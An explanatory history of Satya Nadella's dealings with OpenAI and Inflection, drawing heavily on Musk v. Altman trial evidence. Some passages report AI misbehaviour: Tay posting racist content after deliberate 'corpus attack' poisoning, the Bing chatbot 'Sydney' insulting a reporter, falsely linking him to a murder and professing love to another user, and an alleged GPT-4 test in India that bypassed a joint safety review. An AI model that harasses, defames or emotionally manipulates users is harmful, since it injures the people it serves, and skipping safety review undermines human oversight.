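# Satya Nadella at Microsoft: the OpenAI investment, the Inflection hires and his views on AGI

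## How Nadella came to back OpenAI, 2014 to 2022

Satya Nadella has been chief executive of Microsoft since February 2014. He inherited a cloud business, Azure, which rented out computing power and trailed Amazon Web Services (AWS) in market share. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, or "most economically valuable work" in the wording of OpenAI's charter.

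Microsoft later committed $13 billion to OpenAI. Most of the evidence on how that happened comes from Musk's lawsuit against both companies, which put hundreds of internal emails, slides and depositions on the public record in 2026. The Seattle technology site GeekWire, which read more than 200 of the documents, cautions that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's case.

### Tay and the principles of 2016

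In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Ingram (2016) reported that it had denied the Holocaust. Microsoft took it down after 16 hours and apologised. Nadella stood by the team, writing to them, "Keep pushing, and know that I am with you" (Bariso, *Microsoft's CEO Sent an Extraordinary Email to Employees*). That September he told Quartz he had learned from Tay to build AI that can withstand a "corpus attack", in which people deliberately feed a learning system bad material.

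Nadella published an essay in Slate, "The Partnership of the Future", in June 2016. MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* reprints its six principles: AI should assist humanity, be transparent, raise efficiency without destroying people's dignity, protect privacy, be accountable so that humans can undo unintended harm, and guard against bias.

Some of these are concrete enough to check against what Microsoft did later. Anyone with access to a system can measure whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another. Anyone can also check whether Microsoft withdraws or repairs a product that does harm, as it did with Tay. Transparency is the most demanding. Nadella wrote that people should understand how the technology "sees and analyzes the world", and no one could explain the large neural networks Microsoft later paid for in that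 way. He gave no standard for privacy protections that "earn trust", and almost any product could be said to assist humanity or respect dignity. Nadella was not keen on being graded, and told Quartz that he did not want to "keep a score card".

In his 2017 book, *Hit Refresh*, Nadella restated the principles at greater length. According to the digest in Shortform's *Humans and Machines*, he also asked who gets to build AI and wanted an industry that a privileged few do not control. Microsoft later set up AETHER, an internal committee of senior leaders, to help put the principles into practice. Microsoft's *Our shared responsibility for AI* describes the committee as drafting policy and handling specific cases.

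In the Quartz interview, Nadella said that getting a computer to generate language "is an artificial general intelligence problem; it's not an AI problem". Less than three years later, he invested a billion dollars of Microsoft's money in OpenAI, whose main product was software that generates language.

### A customer on a steep discount

Microsoft had no part in OpenAI's founding. On 12 December 2015, hours after the announcement, Nadella wrote to his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" He added that AWS, which was on the list of donors, "seems to have sneaked in there", and he wondered how open the new lab could be if it depended on Amazon's cloud alone.

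Nadella got his opening within a year, as OpenAI's contract with AWS was due for renewal in September 2016. The contract gave OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million, and Microsoft offered $60 million of Azure for the same price. In practice OpenAI paid $0.24 an hour for a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the computation in training AI, against a list price of $1.15, according to emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. When Altman first told Musk of the deal, in late August 2016, Musk approved, saying that Jeff Bezos of Amazon was "a bit of a tool and Satya is not". But Microsoft had also wanted OpenAI to "evangelize" Azure, and Musk wrote to Altman that the proposal made him feel "nauseous". Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop that part, as GeekWire reported.

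Microsoft expected to lose about $15 million on the arrangement over three years but hoped to improve its reputation. A slide deck from August 2016 lists as benefits "thought leadership", a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPUs and an audience of developers Microsoft did not yet have. OpenAI then used its allowance about twice as fast as planned.

The next request was much larger. OpenAI was training software to play Dota 2, a video game with professional competitions, and in June 2017 Musk called Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers. The software won a match that August. Nadella sent congratulations, and Altman soon replied proposing that they work together on the full five-against-five game, which would need "something like $300M at Azure list prices". Jason Zander, one of Nadella's cloud executives, calculated that this would cost Microsoft roughly $150 million and called it a non-starter. Altman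 then proposed a cheaper version in which OpenAI would share its technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games business. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not pay for the $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits it required. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

Cost decided the matter, but the people weighing a deal with OpenAI also considered Nadella's public position on AI. Zander noted that Microsoft's marketing staff had taken earlier guidance from Nadella to mean that the company did not want "machines beating humans". Nadella had made the same point in his Slate essay a year before, writing that the future was not going to be "human vs. machine". Zander thought his colleagues were being "overly literal", and would have gone ahead if the loss had been small enough to book as marketing.

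By January 2018 the same executives were asking whether to keep subsidising OpenAI. Nadella reported that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of "big AGI breakthroughs", and acknowledged that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than anyone inside Microsoft or among its customers. But he objected that Microsoft was not benefiting from this work. It was "just renting/discounting HW" (hardware), he wrote, and he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited the lab a year earlier and seen no breakthrough coming. Eric Horvitz, later Microsoft's chief scientist, suspected that the Dota work was meant to show "how AI can crush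 humans", in line with Musk's warnings about the technology.

What kept them from walking away was Amazon. One of them wrote that the worst case would be OpenAI leaving for AWS, bad-mouthing Azure, and then producing "some big new innovation that is shared with our competition". (PC Gamer attributes the line to Zander, Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* to Horvitz.)

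The sceptics in this thread had a case on the evidence available in January 2018. OpenAI had a very expensive video-game player and some robotics to show Microsoft, and it did not publish its first GPT language model until June. Nadella's own complaint also proved useful, since the contract he signed eighteen months later dealt with it directly.

### What changed by 2019

OpenAI became something a company could invest in by changing its structure. The nonprofit would stay on top, with a "capped profit" company beneath it that could take investors' money but limited their returns. Scott, who had never seen a structure like it, testified that he learned of it in 2018 over dinner with Altman in Menlo Park.

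The other change was alarm about Google. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models and "got very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the message to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, writing "Very good email that explains why I want us to do this". The exchange first became public in the antitrust case against Google, and Fortune's *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024) was an early report of it.

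Scott and Hood made the same argument formally that month, in a memo asking Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion. According to GeekWire's coverage of Scott's appearance at the trial, they argued that Google had pulled ahead by using training infrastructure of its own design, and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. They warned that building a programme from scratch would be "time-consuming and risky", because Microsoft lacked the people and the experience. They also argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands were so extreme that serving it would teach Microsoft what to build. Google already had such a customer in its own researchers. Scott was now offering OpenAI's demand for computing, which had been the problem a year earlier, in 2018, as a reason to invest.

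Gates disagreed. Nadella said in a deposition (sworn testimony taken before the trial) that Gates was clear about "wanting us to just do our own". Nadella said he and Scott made the decision after concluding that OpenAI's research was more promising than the alternatives. That research was on large language models, which learn by predicting text and are built on a type of neural network called the transformer.

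Documents from 2019 record Scott's alarm about Google and his wish for a demanding customer. The claim that he and Nadella picked OpenAI because they saw the promise of language models deserves more caution, because it comes from testimony Nadella gave years later, when Microsoft was a defendant and he knew how the investment had turned out. It may well be true, and OpenAI had released GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, only in February 2019. But fear of falling behind Google would have been reason enough to sign.

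### A billion dollars and a veto

The companies announced the deal in July 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option on a second billion. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, subject to special terms about AGI that lasted until April 2026. The licence addressed Nadella's complaint in January 2018 that Microsoft was renting out hardware and learning nothing.

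Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous dossier on the case that cites a court order, puts the cap on Microsoft's returns at $20 billion for the first $1 billion invested. It gives caps of $12 billion for a second investment in 2021 and $60 billion for the one in 2023. These figures are probably right, because they sum to $92 billion, the return that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected to the board in a January 2023 memo. That July, Hood wrote to Nadella and others that the cap was neither very constraining nor very generous, given that it "is actually larger than 90% of public companies". She expected Microsoft's main gains to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure, which was not capped.

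Microsoft took no seat on OpenAI's board, but it gained a say over "Major Decisions", which an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 lists as changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, the investors who put in money without running the business. The partnership agreement measured that majority by dollars contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so the other investors could not approve a major decision without it.

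This power let Microsoft block some decisions but not make OpenAI's directors do anything. It also did not extend to hiring or firing the chief executive, as Nadella would discover in 2023. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's acquisitions and investments, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on the board and had never turned down a request for approval. He also acknowledged that Microsoft's share of the capital had at one point reached 98%. An unused veto can still matter, because people tend not to propose what they expect the other side to refuse. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise itself in 2025.

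### From GPT-3 to the IBM email

Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in February 2018, posted that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured the lab. According to notes of a Microsoft meeting the following month, executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they should give some thought to Musk's view.

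In February 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Microsoft and OpenAI closed a second investment, of up to $2 billion, that March, but did not disclose it until January 2023.

Mira Murati, who then ran partnerships at OpenAI, testified about notes she made in 2022. The goal people at OpenAI cited most that year was $100 million in revenue, and Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted to see it before investing again. The evidence for Nadella's position is second-hand, because it is Altman's report of what Nadella said. But Murati wrote the notes at the time, and OpenAI did respond by enlarging its sales operation.

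In April 2022, with a further $10 billion investment in OpenAI under discussion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to the early 1980s, when IBM bought the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft, then a small supplier. IBM let Microsoft keep the right to sell the same software to other companies, and Microsoft came to dominate the industry.

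Asked about the email on the witness stand in May 2026, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". According to GeekWire's report of the testimony, he reasoned that Microsoft could not afford one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without any chips it gave OpenAI. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", he said, and taking on "a massive dependency". To protect itself, Microsoft relied on a licence giving it access to whatever the partnership produced, and tried to keep enough expertise in-house to use it.

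That is close to what Gates had wanted in 2019. Nadella had knowingly chosen speed over independence, and he was about to do so again on ten times the scale.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's suit, filed in federal court in 2024, accused Altman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust. He argued that he had given an estimated $38 million to $44 million to a nonprofit and that its leaders had turned it into a business to enrich themselves. Microsoft was a defendant because Musk alleged that it had knowingly helped them.

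The most awkward document for Microsoft was an email that Scott sent to Nadella and others on 7 March 2018, after hearing of OpenAI's commercial plans. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" he wrote. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott testified that he had only been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to make the deals it was pitching. He said the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board, who turned out to be investing in the new company. That explains why Scott stopped worrying about Hoffman, but it doesn't show whether the other donors knew of the plans. When Musk's lawyer asked whether Microsoft had checked that the deal complied with nonprofit law, Scott did not know.

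Nadella answered the charge by saying that Microsoft had taken an enormous risk on a fledgling lab that no one else was willing to fund, and that the result was "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". The nonprofit is that large if measured by assets, since its stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $200 billion by the time of the trial. Under cross-examination, though, he said he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. His claim that no one else would fund the lab is harder to reconcile with his own company's emails. In 2018 his executives were afraid that Amazon would take OpenAI on, and Google had already won the Dota work. As far as the record shows, neither had offered a billion dollars, so he may be right that no one else was willing to invest that much. His claim about the risk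 is better supported. When Musk's lawyer confronted him with the projected $92 billion return, he replied that it could just as easily have been zero.

Microsoft's lawyer also had Nadella confirm that Musk, who has his phone number, never contacted him to object to the 2019 investment, the GPT-3 licence or the $10 billion deal of 2023. But Musk had objected to the licence in public, and the 2021 investment was secret, so nobody outside the two companies could have objected to it. In its defence, OpenAI maintains that Musk agreed in the summer of 2017 that it needed a for-profit arm, and that talks broke down because he demanded majority ownership and complete control.

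The court never decided whether Microsoft had aided a breach. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The American Bazaar reported that the cut-off dates ran from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk said he had understood what was happening only in late 2022, but his post about Microsoft capturing OpenAI dates from September 2020.

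Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

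## The 2023 Bing launch and the OpenAI board crisis

Microsoft announced its third and largest investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) put the sum at $10 billion, which took Microsoft's total commitment to $13 billion. Negotiations had begun well before ChatGPT's release, so its success did not prompt the deal.

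### The $92 billion target

The $92 billion return in Brad Smith's January 2023 memo was a cap that would grow by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, enough to double it in under four years. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, compared it with what the other investors were due. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay everyone. Microsoft would get a third of that, and the nonprofit $6.08 billion, or about 2%. The nonprofit was also due any profit left after that, but the 20% increases would come out of its share.

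Nadella said in court that the return could as easily have been zero, which is fair given what anyone knew in January 2023. OpenAI's revenue for that whole year was $2 billion, so a $275 billion payout was a distant prospect. But Schizer objected to how OpenAI had agreed to divide any returns, and the risk Microsoft took doesn't resolve that objection.

The 2023 contract also gave Microsoft the right to place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years. Nadella acknowledged that this would make one in ten engineers there a Microsoft employee.

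Nadella also took an interest in OpenAI's sales. In mid-January he texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked if Nadella had a preference. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best", Nadella answered. Two weeks later he asked how many people had subscribed. None had yet, because legal issues had delayed the launch. Altman told him that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most OpenAI's computers could handle, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The $20-a-month subscription went on sale on 1 February.

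GeekWire describes these texts as Microsoft pushing OpenAI to make money from ChatGPT. That is fair, but Altman already wanted to charge for it, because OpenAI was short of capacity and its users were getting poor service.

### Bing and Google's margins

When Nadella first tried OpenAI's new model, in the summer of 2022, he asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then into English. He decided it could change web search. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft unveiled a new version of Bing, its search engine, with a chatbot built on the model, which OpenAI released the next month as GPT-4. When someone asked a question, Bing ran an ordinary web search and gave the model the top results, the recent conversation and standing instructions from Microsoft. The model then wrote an answer with links to its sources.

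Bing had 3% of global searches and Google had 93%, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023). Nadella thought this weakness gave Microsoft an advantage. Answering a question with a large language model costs more than returning a page of links, and he predicted that the gross margin on search was "going to drop forever". Google would bear that drop on nearly all of the world's searches. Microsoft earned about $11 billion a year from search, a small part of its revenue, and could accept a thinner margin in exchange for more users. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* quotes him telling the journalist Joanna Stern, "All I need is a few more users", whereas his competitor had to keep all of its users and all of its margin.

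Nadella's best-known line of the week came in an interview with Nilay Patel of The Verge a few hours after the launch. In *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, Patel asks whether competing with Google's most important product would spoil relations between the companies. Nadella first praises Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He then calls Google "the 800-pound gorilla" of search and hopes that it will want to "come out and show that they can dance", adding, "And I want people to know that we made them dance".

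Google did move quickly, announcing its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event. But when Nadella testified that October in the US government's antitrust case against Google, he admitted that even ChatGPT had not helped Bing's market share, as Naishadham (2023) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*. He blamed unfair tactics by Google. He also came to describe his talk of taking on Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). His reasoning about margins may have been sound, but it depended on some people switching to Bing, and too few did in the first eight months to matter.

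### Sydney

Microsoft gave people on a waiting list access to the chatbot, and some soon published alarming conversations with it. When Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien tested it, it complained about news coverage of its errors, then insulted his looks and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. According to the Associated Press report that NBC DFW carried, the chatbot also claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. In a conversation with Kevin Roose of The New York Times, it called itself Sydney, Microsoft's old codename for the feature, and said that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. When Roose tried changing the subject to buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then went back to talking about love.

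Microsoft traced the trouble to long conversations. It wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that the model could lose track of what it was answering after 15 or more questions, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. Within two weeks of the launch, the company limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. It justified the cap in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* by noting that most people found their answer within five exchanges and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft later relaxed the limit in steps.

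Yusuf Mehdi, the executive in charge of Bing, told NPR that the chatbot's strange replies were "literally a handful of examples" from a million testers, and that lab testing could not have found them. According to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that a company that tried to foresee everything would lose to its competitors, but still thought Microsoft had released Bing irresponsibly, given how many people would use it.

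### Did the launch fit the principles of 2016?

In the Verge interview, Nadella cited the AI principles he had published in 2016 and said that Microsoft had since worked them into its everyday engineering. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the precautions the company took. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI began trying to provoke harmful output from GPT-4 in late summer 2022, and a separate team attacked the Bing version in numerous rounds before release. Microsoft also had a program play the user in simulated conversations, and used GPT-4 to label the harmful replies after checking its labels against people's. The company limited access at first to find problems before most of the public could use the product.

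That is much more than Microsoft did for Tay in 2016. The quick cap on conversations also fits the principle that people should be able to undo unintended harm. But Nadella's lesson from Tay was about deliberate attacks. Although some testers did provoke Bing, O'Brien and Roose got their replies mostly by continuing to talk to it.

Microsoft had already run a public test, which weakens Mehdi's argument that only a public test could have found the problem. On 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies he posted were authentic, though they resembled the ones reporters got in February. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had been testing Sydney in India since late 2020, on earlier models, and had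 used what it learned. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had not at first disclosed the Indian test or its findings, and called such disclosure the bare minimum for meeting Microsoft's own principle of transparency.

Slashdot's *Microsoft Launched Bing Chatbot Despite OpenAI Warning It Wasn't Ready* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had suggested Microsoft go slower with its Bing chatbot and had warned that it might give inaccurate or unhinged answers. Nadella replied in a Wired interview that Microsoft had not launched Sydney on the first day he saw GPT-4, and that some problems appear only with real users.

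In April 2026, The New Yorker reported a more serious allegation, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 itself on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the article, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Microsoft reportedly ran the test against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the safety board that the two companies had set up to review models before release. Microsoft has written that the board did review GPT-4. Both accounts can be true if the review came after the test. If The New Yorker is right, Microsoft bypassed a safeguard it had helped to design, which is a clearer breach of Nadella's principles than anything Sydney wrote to a reporter.

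### 17 to 21 November 2023

By the autumn Microsoft had put OpenAI's models into Office, Windows and its programming tools. On Friday 17 November the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, on which Microsoft had no seat, fired Altman.

The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They told Mira Murati, by then the chief technology officer, the night before, and asked her to take over as interim chief executive. Murati rang Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, at noon Pacific time. Scott wrote to colleagues that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". In their public statement, the directors said they removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat the same day and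 resigned, and several senior researchers followed.

Nadella's first public response was to reassure customers. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), he cited a long-term agreement that gave Microsoft "full access to everything we need" and promised to support Murati. In private, he was soon working on an alternative. At 7:42 on Saturday morning he texted Altman, "Call when done. I have one idea." That evening he forwarded Altman a message from Smith, and Altman replied "kk". Smith wrote that his lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"). The lawyers could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday, and Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

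Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI over four years. Most of the staff held equity they could not yet sell, and Microsoft would have had to match both that equity and their pay.

On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, instead of bringing Altman back. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. On Monday 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, signed it too. Fortune (2023) calculated that by midday Microsoft's market value had risen by $63 billion since Friday's close.

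It was less clear whether Altman had really changed jobs. On Monday, Nadella avoided a question about whether Altman was now a Microsoft employee, saying that Altman was working with Microsoft wherever he was. He also told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and that he would want changes in how OpenAI was governed (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced Altman's return under a new board.

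### How a job offer outweighed a board vote

The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, and Microsoft could not veto it. But the company consisted largely of its employees, who could leave. Normally, quitting would have meant losing their unvested equity, and a new company would have needed money and a great many chips before it could train anything. Microsoft was offering to remove those obstacles, and it already had a licence to the models they had built. The directors could keep Altman out only if they were prepared to lose nearly all the staff.

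Toner gave a similar account in court, testifying that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the threat to leave far more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage to demand his own reinstatement".

Microsoft didn't start the revolt. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Some of them might well have gone elsewhere without Nadella's help, which he says he feared. He said in his deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. At trial he said he wanted "to hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He may have meant the offer as insurance against losing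 them, but it also put pressure on the directors, who had to assume that he would honour it.

### Choosing the new directors

On Tuesday 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman discussed candidates for the new board by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. The court first released the thread with the names blacked out, then released a fuller version when Nadella testified in May 2026. Scott answered "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Nadella opposed her too. Scott proposed Bing Gordon, a veteran of the games industry, but Nadella pointed out that Gordon had spent years on Amazon's board. Neither candidate joined the board, and Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

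Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, for OpenAI's board, and she joined it the following March. His colleagues suggested many other executives, and Scott joked that he could quit for six months and serve on the board himself.

Microsoft did not get the board members it wanted in every case. Altman's final proposal was a three-person board of D'Angelo, who would stay on from the old board; Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Smith thought Summers was "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman wanted to accept anyway and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers joined the board.

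Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof that Microsoft had controlled a charity's board without any formal role in it. One of them, Marc Toberoff, told reporters that a giant for-profit company was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored those views. Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that the outgoing directors had technically made the appointments.

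Nadella's account is accurate, and the outcome with Summers supports it, but it leaves out that the request came from Altman rather than the board. The board had just fired Altman, and he was consulting the company that had offered him a job about who should supervise him if he went back. The directors were free to reject names that Microsoft liked, though by then they were negotiating while almost their entire staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. "Control" overstates what the texts show. They do show Nadella helping to keep people off a charity's board because they had links to his competitors. That reason served Microsoft and had little to do with the charity's purpose.

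### Why the directors acted

Nadella called the old board's handling of the firing "amateur city". He said its members never gave him a specific reason beyond their public statement, and he guessed at "jealousies" or poor communication. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's own board candidates had a background in AI safety, Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem. In testimony quoted by GeekWire, he said OpenAI needed a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

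In fuller accounts of their reasons, the directors accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and cited concerns about safety procedures. Toner and McCauley testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media. McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that OpenAI could launch something so important without the board knowing. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he probably never emailed them about the release. In 2024 Toner added that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes and had not disclosed that he owned its start-up fund, and that two executives had complained to the board of "psychological abuse". A law firm that investigated concluded in March 2024 that his conduct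 "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI released no written report of the investigation.

Windows Central reported that Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India was among the things Altman had failed to share, and that it may have contributed to his removal. OpenAI's lead counsel disputes the allegations. The link is unproven, but if it is right, Microsoft helped cause the kind of safety dispute that Nadella told the jury was not the problem.

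Nadella has the stronger case about how the board handled the firing. The directors gave their largest investor a few minutes' notice. They did not give staff an explanation that persuaded them to stay, and they had no answer when staff threatened to leave. These failures don't show whether the directors were right about Altman. Nadella had decided to back Altman by Saturday morning, when by his own account he did not know why the board had fired him.

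### The observer seat

The day after the settlement, Meyer (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that things had come full circle. Altman was back, Toner and McCauley were out, and Microsoft had kept its supplier without paying $25 billion for the staff. Nadella had asked for a change in OpenAI's governance, and Microsoft got a modest one, a nonvoting observer on the board.

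Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It told OpenAI in a letter that the role had provided insight into the board's work "without compromising its independence", and that the new directors' progress had made it unnecessary. Meyer (2024), in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*, thought that scrutiny from competition regulators was also a reason. European officials had decided earlier that year that Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI, but they were now reviewing AI partnerships more broadly, and regulators in Britain and the United States were also watching. Apple had reportedly been about to get an observer seat too, but did not take one. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors.

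## The Inflection hires and the new OpenAI contracts, 2024 to 2026

Nadella had started building an alternative to OpenAI before Microsoft gave up its observer seat. On 19 March 2024, four months after the board crisis, he put Mustafa Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, with Karén Simonyan as its chief scientist. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. In 2022 he and Simonyan had started Inflection with Reid Hoffman, the Microsoft director. Almost all of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft with them. One of those employees, Jordan Hoffmann, took charge of Microsoft's AI hub in London, according to TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger*.

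### Taking the staff and leaving the company

Press reports say Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, but it did not buy the company. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, gives the best account of what Microsoft got for the money, though the authority blacked out the individual sums.

Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement. Inflection could keep using its models and sell them to others. Microsoft made another payment for Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claim against it over the hiring. It also enlarged its existing line of credit to Inflection and loosened the conditions, and agreed to lend Inflection some of the engineers it had just hired, to help with the transition.

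Inflection's main product was Pi, a free chatbot meant as a friendly companion. Microsoft told the CMA that it didn't need a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, because it already had Copilot, the renamed Bing chatbot. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" but also showed other motives, which the CMA redacted too. The waiver suggests that the deal was close to a purchase, since an employer that hires a few engineers doesn't normally pay their old company's shareholders. Microsoft had also invested in Inflection.

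What remained of Inflection got a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and shifted its focus from consumers to businesses. It offered its latest model, Inflection 2.5, to other companies, including through Azure. In August it announced a limit on how many messages people could send to Pi.

### Why Britain called it a merger

The CMA opened a formal inquiry in July 2024 and decided on 4 September that the hires and the agreements together amounted to a merger. Under British law, the "enterprise" that changes hands can be just a group of employees and their know-how, if they allow a business activity to continue. The CMA reasoned that AI models go out of date quickly, so the core of a business like Inflection is the team that can build the next model. Microsoft had hired nearly all of that team, and the licence let the team carry on with its plans for consumer products.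 The CMA added that hiring a team could fall within its powers even if the buyer acquired no other assets.

The deal also met the CMA's size test. The CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of British visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, with Inflection contributing at most five percentage points. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the grounds that the 2019 investment had let Microsoft influence OpenAI's policy. Without ChatGPT, the two companies' combined share would probably have been well below 25%.

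The CMA claimed the power to block the deal but cleared it because Inflection was too weak for its loss to matter. Pi had few users and had not kept adding more. Competitors were not worried by its main selling point, emotional intelligence, and could easily copy its features. None of the potential business customers the CMA asked saw anything that made Inflection's models more attractive than those of established rivals. This reasoning would not apply if a company hired away the staff of a stronger competitor.

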